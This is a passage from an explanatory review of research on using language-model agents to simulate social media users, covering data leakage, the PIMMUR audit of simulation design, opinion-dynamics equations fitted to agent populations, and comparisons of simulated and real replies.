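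Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original experiment, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the model described a two-player game. In a population, the strategy it described would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would settle on different names and then stick to them. They also report behaviour that a memorised ending would not predict. A small committed minority could overturn an established name, and populations of Llama-3.1-70B sometimes abandoned an agreed name without one.

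This is a good argument that interaction between the agents mattered in the naming game, but it doesn't show whether people behave the same way as populations of language models. Unlike most simulated platforms, the naming game also gives agents little to copy from the literature. All names are equally good, so published research can't reveal which one to choose, whereas research on social media describes both echo chambers and the behaviour thought to produce them. Flint Ashery and colleagues think that leakage may rule out some experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In their informal tests, most models generated explanations that attributed their choices to published research.

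### Six principles and an audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) turns objections of this kind into a checklist of six principles for simulations used to support claims about human society. Studies of how AI agents behave among themselves don't have to meet them.

| Principle | What it requires | A design that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Agents in a study of network growth differ only in their names and numbers of friends |
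| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | One agent reads a statement, written by the researcher, that ten others chose option A |
| Memory | Agents keep what they have learned and update it | Agents in a rumour study only paraphrase the message they have just received |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | A fake-news study tells agents to favour information that fits their existing beliefs |
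| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out what the study is testing | Agents receive a list of friends and enemies, which gives away a test of a well-known theory of friendship |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | The only benchmark is a mathematical model |

Whether a design breaks Minimal-Control depends on the research question. Making most of the agents selfish spoils a study of how people in general share resources, but it is fine in a study of how selfish people share.

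The PIMMUR team searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and found 576 studies in 350 papers. Of these, 91.1% broke at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The rest broke none of the principles the team could check, but had published too little for it to check all six. Most studies passed Profile, Interaction and Memory, which were easy to meet. Giving the agents occupations, for example, was enough to pass Profile. Among studies with enough information, 46.7% passed Minimal-Control, 37.7% passed Unawareness and 36.1% passed Realism. The pass rate for Realism was higher among studies of polarization and echo chambers, at 58.1%, but only 35.0% among studies of network formation.

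To test Unawareness, the team showed the studies' instructions to six models from 2026 and asked what each experiment was about. The models guessed correctly in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier pilot of 39 papers with older models such as GPT-4o, the figure was 50.8%. The team concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of papers, so the models may not account for the whole increase. The test can also fail a study based on guesses by models the study never used. If a simulation from 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, a correct guess by a 2026 model doesn't prove that the original agents knew what the experiment was about.

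Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that recognising an experiment does not necessarily change how an agent behaves in it. The PIMMUR team's best evidence that recognition can change behaviour comes from repeating five experiments, on social balance, herding, network growth, fake news and message chains. When the team enforced the PIMMUR principles, several of the original results weakened or disappeared, although the growth experiment still produced an unequal network.

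The least reliable part of the audit is the finding that 50.6% of prompts steered the agents towards the outcome. Six language models judged the prompts, and the team compared their verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations. Agreement averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.6 passed 28% of the studies on this principle, while Gemini 3.7 passed 73%. The models often mistook personality traits for steering, whereas the human judges accepted such traits as a way to make agents differ. This error would make the share of steered studies look too high.

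The audit thus relies here on the kind of judge that Larooij and Törnberg distrust. Its overall conclusion is more secure, because Realism depends on a more factual question, whether the researchers compared their results with human data, and 63.9% of the studies with enough information failed that test.

The PIMMUR team doesn't offer a way to remove a model's knowledge of past experiments, but suggests trying models trained only on historical texts, which could not describe experiments devised after about 1950. This would be awkward for simulating social media, because those texts wouldn't describe follows or reposts either.

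### The reply: explore now and correct known faults

Anthis and colleagues accept most of the faults but consider them tractable. They list five: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, eagerness to please, alienness, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. For several, they point to remedies that researchers have already tried.

Their example of too little variety is a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the opponent gets 20 extra. Language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17. One remedy is to give the model much more information about each person. A team led by Joon Sung Park, who also led the work on *Generative Agents*, put transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 people into the prompts. The agents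 matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

Inaccurate portrayals are harder to correct, because companies train their models to avoid stereotypes. A model that makes half of its simulated chief executives women may be avoiding a stereotype, but it is also inaccurate, since about 90% of the executives of the largest US companies were men in 2024. Anthis and colleagues therefore want researchers to remove the biases that make a simulation less accurate and keep those that real people have. To make the model less sycophantic, they suggest asking it to predict, as an outside expert, what a person would do, instead of telling it to play that person.

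The strongest result they cite comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to predict the average effects in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. On a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 91% and laypeople scored 84%. Newer models are far more capable. But Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict, which is where a simulation is most useful.

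Success at predicting survey experiments is also weak evidence about a simulated platform, where each agent's output becomes another agent's input. If agents are slightly too polite, the error affects each survey answer separately, but on a platform each polite post may prompt a politer reply. Larooij and Törnberg's sceptical review excluded studies of agents that act alone, including the one with the 1,052 interviews. The favourable evidence and the review are therefore largely about different tasks, and success at one doesn't refute criticism of the other.

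For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm because a study with people will follow. They also encourage researchers to register a simulation's predictions publicly before anyone collects the human data, which would rule out leakage from that study's results. They say the available remedies may not be enough for alienness and unfamiliar settings, and they hope more capable models will help. The PIMMUR team's figures suggest that greater capability has a drawback, if better models are also better at recognising the experiment.

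### Sceptics who build simulations

Larooij and Törnberg give nearly the same advice. They consider language-model simulations most useful early in theorising, for trying out ideas quickly. They also build such simulations, and their 500-agent platform appeared in August 2025, a few months after the preprint of their critical review.

They reconcile the two by limiting what they claim for the platform. It is meant to be a minimal model with only a few kinds of action, and they did not try to match the exact figures of any real network. They describe the findings as a "starting-point for further inquiry". They also took some of the precautions they found missing elsewhere. They ran the main version five times and repeated the basic simulation with two other language models, which gave the same broad patterns.

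This is only a partial answer by the standards of their own review. Repeated runs and different models address robustness, but the main evidence that the platform resembles real ones is that it reproduces well-known patterns, and they warn that data leakage can compromise such evidence. Limiting the agents to a small set of actions also doesn't make them simple.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that the method is still worthwhile because it captured a feedback loop that would otherwise have been hard to study. Emotional and partisan reactions determine what people repost, reposts determine which accounts others discover and follow, and follows determine what people see next. The model of Sasahara and colleagues already had a loop between posts and ties, so the language model's contribution must come from the agents' reactions to the words in posts.

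## Does text in the loop change the network and the opinions?

A rude sentence can make a post less persuasive to language-model agents, even if the post's stance stays the same. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* tests this with a post in favour of remote work. Its author has an opinion of 0.6 on a scale from -1 to 1, and its readers have opinions of -0.2, -0.4 or -0.6. One version says that working from home helps people focus and saves them the commute. The other adds that anyone who thinks otherwise isn't paying attention. On average, readers moved 0.23 towards the author's opinion after the polite version, but only 0.06 after the rude one. The researchers repeated each combination of reader and tone 20 times and held everything else constant.

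Each trial involved only one reader and one post, and the reader could not follow or unfollow anyone. The effect might grow over a whole simulation, because offended readers unfollow the rude accounts and then see different posts. It might also average out.

### Three real networks

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, compared a simulation with coupled generation against an equation and against real networks. They used tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, tweets about the war in Ukraine, and posts about the 2024 US election on Bluesky, a platform similar to X. From each dataset they kept about 1,000 very active users, with ties based on who reposted whom. Each simulation began with roughly 6,000 real posts and ran for 2,000 steps. One step goes like this:

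1. The program picks a user at random and shows them some posts from accounts they follow, and possibly some recommended ones.
2. A language model reads these posts and the user's own recent posts. It decides whether the user is now for, against or neutral, and writes a new post.
3. With probability *p*, the user also reconsiders their ties. The model reads recent posts from the accounts the user follows and chooses at most one to unfollow.
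4. The model then reads recent posts from five accounts the user doesn't follow, which the program has drawn at random, and chooses one to follow.

Gu and colleagues ran this simulation five times with each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-72B. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The equation baseline, which builds on the model of Sasahara and colleagues, stores opinions as numbers and moves each user's opinion towards those of the accounts they follow. When a user changes a tie, they drop the account whose opinion is furthest from their own and add the candidate whose opinion is closest. A second baseline changes opinions and ties at random.

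The table gives the average gap between the simulated and real values of four network measures, so lower is better. For users who changed stance in the real data, the last column gives the share whose new stance the simulation got right. The language-model rows show the range across the five models.

| Data | Method | Modularity error | Clustering error | Path length error | Assortativity error | Stance correct |
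|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Random | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.429 | 0.106 | 33% |
| COVID-19 | Equation | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.295 | 0.070 | 34% |
| COVID-19 | Language models | 0.026–0.029 | 0.007–0.011 | 0.248–0.258 | 0.029–0.033 | 34–40% |
| Ukraine | Random | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.208 | 0.191 | 33% |
| Ukraine | Equation | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.132 | 0.091 | 41% |
| Ukraine | Language models | 0.019–0.023 | 0.007–0.017 | 0.051–0.068 | 0.077–0.084 | 39–46% |
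| Bluesky | Random | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 33% |
| Bluesky | Equation | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 40% |
| Bluesky | Language models | 0.016–0.024 | 0.003–0.008 | 0.036–0.044 | 0.006–0.013 | 37–45% |

On the COVID-19 data, all five language models beat the equation on every network measure and cut the modularity error by more than half. On the Ukraine data, they also did better on most measures, although the equation matched clustering better than three of them. On the Bluesky data, the equation beat all five on path length and assortativity. Random changes also gave a more accurate path length there than any language model.

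These are averages of absolute errors, so they don't show whether a simulation made the camps too separate or too mixed. *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, an earlier version of the project, gives the underlying values for a partly different set of models. The real Ukraine network had a modularity of 0.37, and the equation raised it to 0.41. Most of the language models made the network too tightly clustered, with clustering scores between 0.11 and 0.12, compared with 0.085 in the real network. The equation came closest, with 0.072.

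The results for stance are much weaker than those for the network. Accuracy over all users is usually between 80% and 90%, but only because most people never change their minds, so a simulation can score well by leaving their stances unchanged. Gu and colleagues therefore counted only the users who changed. Guessing at random among the three possible stances would get a third of these users right, and knowing that they had changed and guessing between the other two stances would get half right. The language models got between 34% and 46% right. On Bluesky, the equation was more accurate than three of the five language models.

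### What else differs from the equation

The equation baseline has no text, but it also makes its choices differently from the language models. It always drops the most distant account and adds the closest, while a language model might drop someone for being repetitive and keep someone it disagrees with. A less rigid equation could allow for that too, so reading the posts may not be why the language models did better.

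*Agent-based Modeling* describes one such equation. Its agents write text, a program scores each text as a number, and a rule then picks ties from the scores. Each possible contact gets a weight of e<sup>−*βd*</sup>, where *d* is the distance between the contact's expressed opinion and the agent's own underlying opinion. With *β* at 2, an agent making a single choice is about 2.7 times as likely to pick a contact at a distance of 0.1 as one at 0.6. As *β* grows, the agent becomes more likely to pick the nearest contact, and in the limit it always does. The experiments in *Agent-based Modeling* use this extreme case, but a researcher could fit *β* to a real network. If an equation with a fitted *β* matched the COVID-19 network as well as Qwen did, Qwen's advantage in the table would come from sometimes choosing more distant contacts, not from reading the posts.

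The rate of tie changes is another problem. The language model selects which ties to drop and add, but *p* sets how often, and Gu and colleagues fitted it to each real network. The best values were 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for COVID-19 and 0.5 for Ukraine. They do not report what rate they used for the equation, or how they set the strength of influence between its users. The earlier version of the project doesn't give these details either. If the equation ran at a rate chosen to suit the language models, or at one rate for all three datasets, some of its error comes from that choice.

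The fitted rates also mean that some of the networks hardly changed. Over 2,000 steps, a rate of 0.03 gives about 60 tie changes on Bluesky, compared with about 400 for COVID-19 and 1,000 for Ukraine. Even if the 1,000 Bluesky users had only one tie each, 60 changes would affect 6% of the network. Most of the match with the real network must therefore come from the starting network, which was real. Gu and colleagues do not report how well the unchanged starting network would have scored, so readers cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from the simulation.

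The loop also has little time to run. With 1,000 users and 2,000 steps, each user gets about two turns. Ana might read a post and unfollow its author on her first turn, then see a slightly different feed on her second, which would be her last.

The candidate list matters as well, and an ordinary program draws it up. On the COVID-19 data, Gu and colleagues tried five ways of choosing the accounts a user could follow. Final modularity was 0.689 with random candidates, 0.745 when the program suggested users with the most similar text, and 0.679 when it suggested users far away in the network. The range of 0.066 is as large as the equation's whole modularity error on that dataset. (They also report effects on "stance polarization", but they measure this as the gap between the share for and the share against. A population split down the middle scores 0, and one in complete agreement scores 1.)

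### Different choices, similar networks

Gu and colleagues then gave each model the same prompts, taken from all the decisions about ties in one run. Two models picked both the same account to drop and the same account to add only about 30% of the time. Pairs of models agreed on whom to unfollow in 58% to 74% of cases, and most pairs agreed on whom to follow in 44% to 55%. Random choices among the five candidates to follow would match 20% of the time, so the models do respond to something they have in common. Gu and colleagues read the disagreements as systematic differences between the models. However, they used a temperature of 1 and don't report how often a model repeats its choice when given the same prompt twice, so an unknown share of the disagreement is due to chance.

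The disagreement between models barely affects the network measures. On the COVID-19 data, all five modularity errors lie between 0.026 and 0.029, although any two models usually made different choices. This suggests that modularity depends mostly on what the five simulations share, such as the starting network, the rate of change and how the program draws candidates. The wording of posts could still affect which users gain or lose followers, but that would not show up in any of the four network measures.

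After choosing an account, each model was also prompted to explain its choice. OpenAI's model mentioned emotional tone more than the others did, and Mistral more often mentioned usefulness and moral issues. These explanations are poor evidence that tone or morals caused the choices, because the models wrote them afterward.

One further experiment kept the starting network and all other settings the same and changed only the text. From step 500, the program showed some users an invented news item, which reported either that a vaccine had been extremely effective or that people had died suddenly after vaccination. Average opinion became more favourable to vaccines in both cases. Gu and colleagues attribute the shift after the bad news to the pro-vaccine majority defending vaccines more actively. Gemini's bias towards vaccination could also have produced this result, since in an earlier test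 it often wrote neutral or supportive posts even when the prompt assigned it the most anti-vaccine opinion possible. The network hardly changed. Its modularity was 0.560 without news, 0.003 lower with the good news and 0.006 lower with the bad.

### Learning from conversation

*The PIMMUR Principles*, the audit of simulations described earlier, includes three experiments relevant to the same question. They repeat studies in which agents originally received social facts directly, as labels or counts, but require the agents to work out these facts by talking to each other.

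The first experiment is about social balance, a theory from the 1940s about groups of three. A group is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original design, every agent saw labels showing who was friends with whom and decided whether to change its own relationships. The PIMMUR team started ten runs from each of the 64 possible combinations of likes and dislikes, using Llama 3 70B. In the original design, 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced, compared with 34.4% in the redesigned version. Agents in the redesigned version often stayed friends with two people who disliked each other, and remarked on the awkwardness without taking sides.

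The redesign changed several things, so the team also added the changes one at a time. The step labelled "Interaction" had a negligible effect. Adding varied personas lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and adding the "Unawareness" step brought the drop to 26 points, which is the whole difference between the two designs. (The paper does not say outright that the figures are cumulative, but they only fit together that way.)

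The experiment can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of hiding the theory, because the Unawareness step introduces both. According to the methods section, that step hides the theory and also replaces relationship labels with a group conversation, from which agents have to infer how the other two get on. In the Interaction step, agents describe their own relationships in ordinary words, which a program converts back into likes and dislikes. Putting their relationships into words made little difference, and over half of the drop came from giving the agents personalities.

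The second experiment concerns herding. In the original, an agent answers a multiple-choice question after reading how many others chose each option. In the repeat, the agent talks with other agents whose prompts tell them to favour a particular answer, and it has to work out what the group thinks. The 2,152 questions were mostly about everyday social situations, with some on difficult science. Agents changed their answers less often after a conversation. The odds ratio between the two designs was 1.54, so if 40% of agents switched after seeing the counts, about 30% would switch after talking. The lower rate could reflect the quality of the arguments in the conversation as well as the missing count, because a weak argument may be less persuasive than a bare statement that ten others chose B.

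The third experiment is about how networks grow. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia published the original in 2023. Agents join a network one by one, see a list of names with each agent's number of friends, and choose whom to befriend. In many real networks, a few members have very many ties, and the usual explanation is preferential attachment to members who are already popular. The original simulation produced a similarly broad distribution of ties only when agents saw nothing except names, or when they also saw the numbers of friends and the program kept reshuffling the names. The program reshuffled them because the model favored some names over others.

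The PIMMUR team hid the numbers and gave every agent a personality. Each newcomer had a short chat with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose up to three friends. With 300 agents, this takes almost 45,000 conversations per run. The distribution of ties remained broad. The team summarised it with an exponent for how quickly well-connected agents become rare, which was 1.90 in their repeat of the original design and 2.13 in the new one. Agents with twice as many friends were thus about 3.7 times as rare in the repeat and 4.4 times as rare in the new design. The difference is well within the margin of error, and rephrasing the original prompts changed the exponent by as much.

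A group pattern can stay the same when conversation replaces numbers, even though its cause has probably changed. Newcomers in the redesigned version couldn't see who was popular, and may instead have found the same few agents likeable. One could check this by testing whether an agent's chance of gaining a friend rises with its number of friends, after controlling for its personality. Hiding popularity also makes the growth experiment less realistic as a simulation of social media, where users can usually see follower counts.

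### The Italian election of 2022

The studies so far mostly concern ties. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* provides a closer comparison for opinions, because the researchers ran an equation alongside the language model on the same ties. Their 100 agents took party leanings, activity levels and typical toxicity from Italian Twitter users in 2022. The agents discussed civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and a welfare payment called the citizens' income. The network started either empty or fully connected, and agents could follow and unfollow each other for 21 simulated days. The researchers used two small or old models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 70B, in versions without safety filters, and ran each combination of settings ten times.

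At the end of each day, the language model updated the opinions of the active agents. The researchers separately calculated new opinions with the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, which places an agent's new opinion between the average of its contacts' opinions and its own original opinion. If Eva started at 0.8, her contacts average 0.2 and both count equally, she moves to 0.5. The calculation used the ties that the language-model agents had formed, but its results never affected those ties. The comparison therefore tests how opinions change on a given network, and it can't show whether a purely numerical simulation would have built the same network.

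Both methods moved opinions towards neutral, and polarization declined under all settings. The language model changed opinions in sudden steps, whereas the equation changed them gradually. The methods differed most on civil rights, where the language model moved one centrist coalition, the Third Pole, to full approval and left the others where they were, while the equation moved several coalitions, especially the Right, towards the middle. In the language-model version, coalitions that started from the same position followed exactly the same path. This would be unexpected if different conversations had persuaded them, and it suggests that the agents' starting scores mattered more than what they read.

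The simulated ties fit the real data less well than the averages suggest. The researchers calculated the share of each coalition's replies that went to its own side, then correlated the simulated shares with the real ones. With the smaller model and a feed based on follows and popularity, the typical correlation was 0.85. But there are only four coalitions, and with four points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, which about 91% of the runs did not. For replies between coalitions, which provide twelve points, the typical correlation was between 0.17 and 0.4, and the correlation was not significant in 66% of the runs.

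The simulation matched real data less well on toxicity. The researchers scored replies with a program called Detoxify and measured how toxic the worst 5% were for each pair of coalitions. The correlation with real data was not significant in 98% of runs for replies within a coalition and 97% for replies across coalitions. Within coalitions, there was little variation to correlate with, because real users in all four were about equally toxic towards their own side. Low variation doesn't explain the result across coalitions, where the simulation greatly exaggerated hostility between some pairs and understated it between others. The agents' tone was also more uniform than that of real users, even though the models had no safety filters.

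If hostile replies cause people to unfollow each other, a simulation that puts the hostility in the wrong places will also break the wrong ties. This study can't show whether that happened, because its agents almost never unfollowed anyone. The researchers think 21 days may have been too short.

### Fitting equations to language models

Several recent studies test how well a simple equation describes a population of language models that exchange text. The simplest candidate is the DeGroot equation, in which everyone repeatedly adopts a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. It predicts that three equally influential agents who start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 will settle at 0.6, and that they will settle at -0.6 if they start at -0.9, -0.6 and -0.3. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the agents usually reached agreement, but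 that their final opinion depended very little on their starting opinions.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a likely reason. They put 30 agents on fixed networks and had them argue about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. A program scored the stance of each post between -1 and 1. They then fitted equations of this form:

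- new opinion = *s* × own current opinion + *n* × contacts' average + *o* × own starting opinion + *k* × *B*

The four weights, *s*, *n*, *o* and *k*, add up to 1. *B* is a fixed opinion that pulls on every agent equally, regardless of its starting opinion or what its contacts write. Without *B*, the equation is Friedkin and Johnsen's if it includes the starting opinion, and DeGroot's if it doesn't. Some versions also gave more weight to contacts with similar opinions.

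Including *B* reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Giving weight to starting opinions or to similar contacts made almost no difference. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted weights were 0.669 for *s*, 0.004 for *n*, 0.038 for *o* and 0.289 for *k*, with *B* at 0.85. If an agent and all its contacts start at -0.5, an averaging equation would leave them there because they all agree. The fitted equation instead moves them to -0.11 after one step and 0.15 after two, so they change sides without anyone having argued for the other side. They eventually settle at about 0.69.

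Contacts had more influence in other combinations of model and topic. For Gemma 3 on gun control, contacts had a weight of 0.165, close to the 0.172 for the fixed opinion. Probine and colleagues also tried equations with no social influence, in which each agent drifts towards *B*. These equations had the lowest error on at least one measure for several combinations, but the researchers still found that contacts added some predictive value overall.

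This could also come from the prompts or from the program that scores the posts, so it doesn't prove that the model "believes" *B*. The prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned stance, and a different design might give other weights. Since the ties were fixed, the study also provides no evidence about whom agents would choose to follow.

Given this finding, the drift to neutral under both methods in the Italian simulation could come from averaging across opposed coalitions or from a pull towards a fixed neutral opinion. A population that starts mostly on one side would separate the two explanations, since only averaging would keep it on that side. The response to vaccine news in the simulation by Gu and colleagues needs a similar check, with a population that starts out mostly opposed to vaccines, especially since the pull that Probine and colleagues measured tended to matter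 most on vaccines.

### When agents see numbers as well

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 agents on fixed networks and had pairs of neighbours debate whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. Half the agents started strongly in favour and half strongly against. In each debate, one agent argued its case and the other could accept, reject or ignore the argument, changing its own opinion by at most one point on a seven-point scale.

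With Gemma 3 4B, almost no agents changed their opinions in 100 rounds, whether neighbours mostly agreed or mostly disagreed. When the researchers also told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, many agents moved towards agreement with the statement, provided the network had enough ties between the two sides. With Llama 3.2 3B, agents changed their opinions through debate alone, and the extra information affected how far and in which direction they moved.

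For Gemma, then, a summary of the neighbours' opinions had an effect that their arguments did not. This fits the herding experiment, where agents followed a stated count more readily than a conversation. Both results come from small models, but they make it risky to assume that numbers are just a simplified version of text. Some studies give agents only the numbers. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), for instance, has agents choose between two opinions without seeing their neighbours' arguments. Such a study may measure how strongly a model responds to majorities, which could be quite different from how it responds to posts.

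### An experiment that isolates the text

None of these studies runs the same simulation with and without readable posts. Such an experiment would keep the language model, personas, starting network, rate of tie changes and method of drawing candidates the same, and change only what agents see of each other's posts. It would need at least three versions:

- Text: agents read the posts as their authors wrote them.
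- Shuffled text: before showing a post, the program swaps its words with those of another post that has the same stance score. Each account still takes the right side, but in someone else's words.
- Numbers: agents see only the stance score of each post, such as 0.6.

Suppose Ana wrote the earlier post about night buses and Carla wrote the one about freeloaders, both with a score of 0.6. In the text version, Ben may unfollow Carla and keep following Ana. With shuffled text, Ben still sees insults, but they could appear under either name, so Carla is no more likely than Ana to lose followers. In the numbers version, Ben can't tell the two apart. If all three versions produce equally separate camps, stance alone is enough to explain the camps. The versions could still differ in who becomes popular, so the researchers should compare the Gini coefficient of follower counts as well as modularity.

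The numbers version needs an extra control, because agents may respond more strongly to a score than to a post, as Gemma did. A fourth version could replace every post with a stock sentence such as "I support higher fares." If agents behave differently with stock sentences than with scores, the format has an effect. In a simulation with replies, the shuffling would also have to keep each reply with the post it answers, or the replies would not make sense.

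The researchers should also score the unchanged starting network, and an equation whose rate of change and *β* they have fitted as carefully as the language-model version's settings. They could fit all of these on one period and test them on a later one, so that no method is fitted to the network used to judge it. Measuring opinions also takes care. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) asks agents for their opinions directly, but removes the question from their memory so that it can't influence the rest of the discussion. It also words each topic both positively and negatively, which helps separate a model's view of the topic from a general tendency to agree.

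Once Ben makes a different choice in one version, later feeds differ too, so comparing two single runs would show little. Repeated runs solve this for the group-level results. For individual decisions, the researchers could adapt the method Gu and colleagues used to compare models, and give one model the same sequence of decisions with the posts in each format. Asking for every decision twice in the same format would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

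The computing time is manageable. Gu and colleagues estimate that 2,000 steps take four to five hours on one A100, a processor widely used in AI research, with a compressed model of 30 to 70 billion parameters. Running four versions on three datasets, five times each, would therefore take 240 to 300 hours. Longer runs would be better, because two turns per user leave little time for posts and ties to affect each other. Ten times as many steps would take roughly ten times as long.

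## Do simulated users write and react like people?

An experiment that varies only the text would show how language-model agents respond to words, but would compare them only with each other. To learn about a real platform, researchers also have to compare agents with people. They usually take a record of what real users did, put a language model in the same situation, and see how much its behaviour differs from the users'.

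### Predicting a user's next message

Münker and colleagues collected tweets about US and German politics from the first half of 2023. The posts came from members of the two national parliaments, and the replies came from ordinary users. The researchers kept only the most active users and dropped retweets, messages with links and anything under 32 characters.

They then used two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The prompted version received information about the user in its instructions: a name, a party and a topic for a politician, or a series of earlier posts with the user's replies for an ordinary user. The researchers first trained the fine-tuned version further on real messages from the dataset. Each version wrote a message, which the researchers compared with the user's real one.

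The first figure in each table cell is for the prompted version and the second is for the fine-tuned one. The length ratio is the length of the simulated message divided by the length of the real one. The last column shows how well the positive or negative tone of the simulated messages tracked that of the real ones. A perfect match would score 1 in every column.

| Messages | Word overlap (BLEU) | Length ratio | Correlation of tone |
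|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 → 0.085 | 1.63 → 1.00 | 0.44 → 0.62 |
| English replies | 0.019 → 0.239 | 1.32 → 0.92 | 0.39 → 0.59 |
| German posts | 0.009 → 0.025 | 1.14 → 1.02 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| German replies | 0.005 → 0.021 | 1.96 → 0.79 | 0.07 → 0.25 |

Fine-tuning improved word overlap in all four rows, but overlap rose far above zero only for the English replies. The German tone scores are unreliable because the program that measured tone was trained on English text.

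Researchers designed BLEU to judge machine translation. It calculates what share of the single words in the generated text, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the real text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty if the generated text is too short. Suppose Ben's real reply to a post about bus fares was "Buses already cost too much." The sentence "Buses already cost too little" shares four of five words, three of four pairs, two of three triples and one of two four-word sequences, so it scores 0.67 (ignoring punctuation). "No, fares are high enough" makes Ben's point but scores 0 because it uses none of his words.

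A realistic post can still get a low BLEU score. Unlike a translator, who has to convey a given text, someone replying to a politician can make a joke, change the subject or bring up something they heard that morning. If the same person answered the same post on two different days, the second answer would probably score badly against the first. None of these studies measured how closely a person's own answers match each other, so nobody knows what score a perfect simulation would get.

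### A repeat with larger models

The jump in the English replies did not reappear in a later experiment by members of the same group. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, used three models with 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as before, and tested them on 650 users per language who were not in the training data. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored 0.083 in English and 0.095 in German, and the earlier gap between the languages had also disappeared.

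One possible explanation is that the earlier model had learned some users' stock phrases. Münker and colleagues tested it on new messages but do not say whether these came from new users, and very active users tend to repeat themselves. The two experiments also used different tweet samples and models, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is correct.

Schwager and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that received no information about the user. Its word-overlap score in English was 0.076, compared with 0.083 for the model that had the user's past replies and a biography. Nearly all the overlap therefore came from learning what replies on X generally look like, rather than from knowing the person.

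To compare meaning as well as wording, they used a program that represents each text as a list of numbers and measures the distance between lists, where 0 means that the lists point in the same direction. Fine-tuning reduced the distance between generated and real text from 0.420 to 0.397 in English and hardly changed it in German. On comments from a Luxembourgish news site, fine-tuning made the length much more realistic but increased the distance from 0.579 to 0.605. The models learned the form of a comment more reliably than its content. In one English example, a user complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real reply was a laughing emoji and "Story of my life." The prompted model wrote "That is annoying", while the fine-tuned one told the user to be grateful for having a job.

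Written personas, which many simulations use to describe their agents, helped Llama 3.1 less than users' past replies did. Without fine-tuning, the model wrote replies almost five times too long when it had only a biography, but only about 1.1 times too long when it had the user's past replies. The biographies were probably better informed than most personas, because a larger model wrote them after reading the same users' comments. After fine-tuning, adding the biography to the past replies barely helped. More past replies kept helping up to 29, the most tested. Agents such as Larooij and Törnberg's, which have survey-based biographies and no real posts to imitate, lack the more useful kind of information.

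### Choosing whether to reply

Most people ignore most of what they see, so a simulated user also has to stay silent at the right times. Münker and colleagues trained a separate program to predict whether a user would reply to a given post. They report F1 scores of 0.978 in English and 0.703 in German. F1 combines the share of predicted replies that were real with the share of real replies that the program predicted, and a perfect score is 1.

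The English program got its near-perfect result on a test that was easier than the task on a platform. The test used 500 posts that users had answered and 500 that they had not. If a real user answers one post in 100, the English program would produce about three replies per 100 posts, three times as many as the user, because it wrongly predicted a reply to 2.2% of unanswered posts. The German program wrongly predicted a reply to 37% of them and would produce about 37 replies.

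The researchers also counted every unanswered post in their collection as one the user had chosen to ignore, although many users will never have seen those posts. The program may therefore have learned which topics and politicians come up in a user's feed, which is easier than predicting how the user reacts to a post after reading it. The scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from the version that did best on the test data.

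### Telling simulated replies from human ones

For most purposes, a simulation's replies need to resemble those people write, but they don't have to match the exact reply one person gave. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested for this resemblance with a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories. They had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies to real messages from X, Bluesky and a Reddit politics forum. The classifier then had to tell these replies from human ones, and guessing would have been right half the time.

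When the models worked from a persona, which is the usual method, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies harder to detect:

- Adding the persona to a bare prompt had made almost no difference.
- Ten of the user's own past replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
- Earlier posts by the same user on related subjects lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
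- Fine-tuning helped some models and made others easier to detect.
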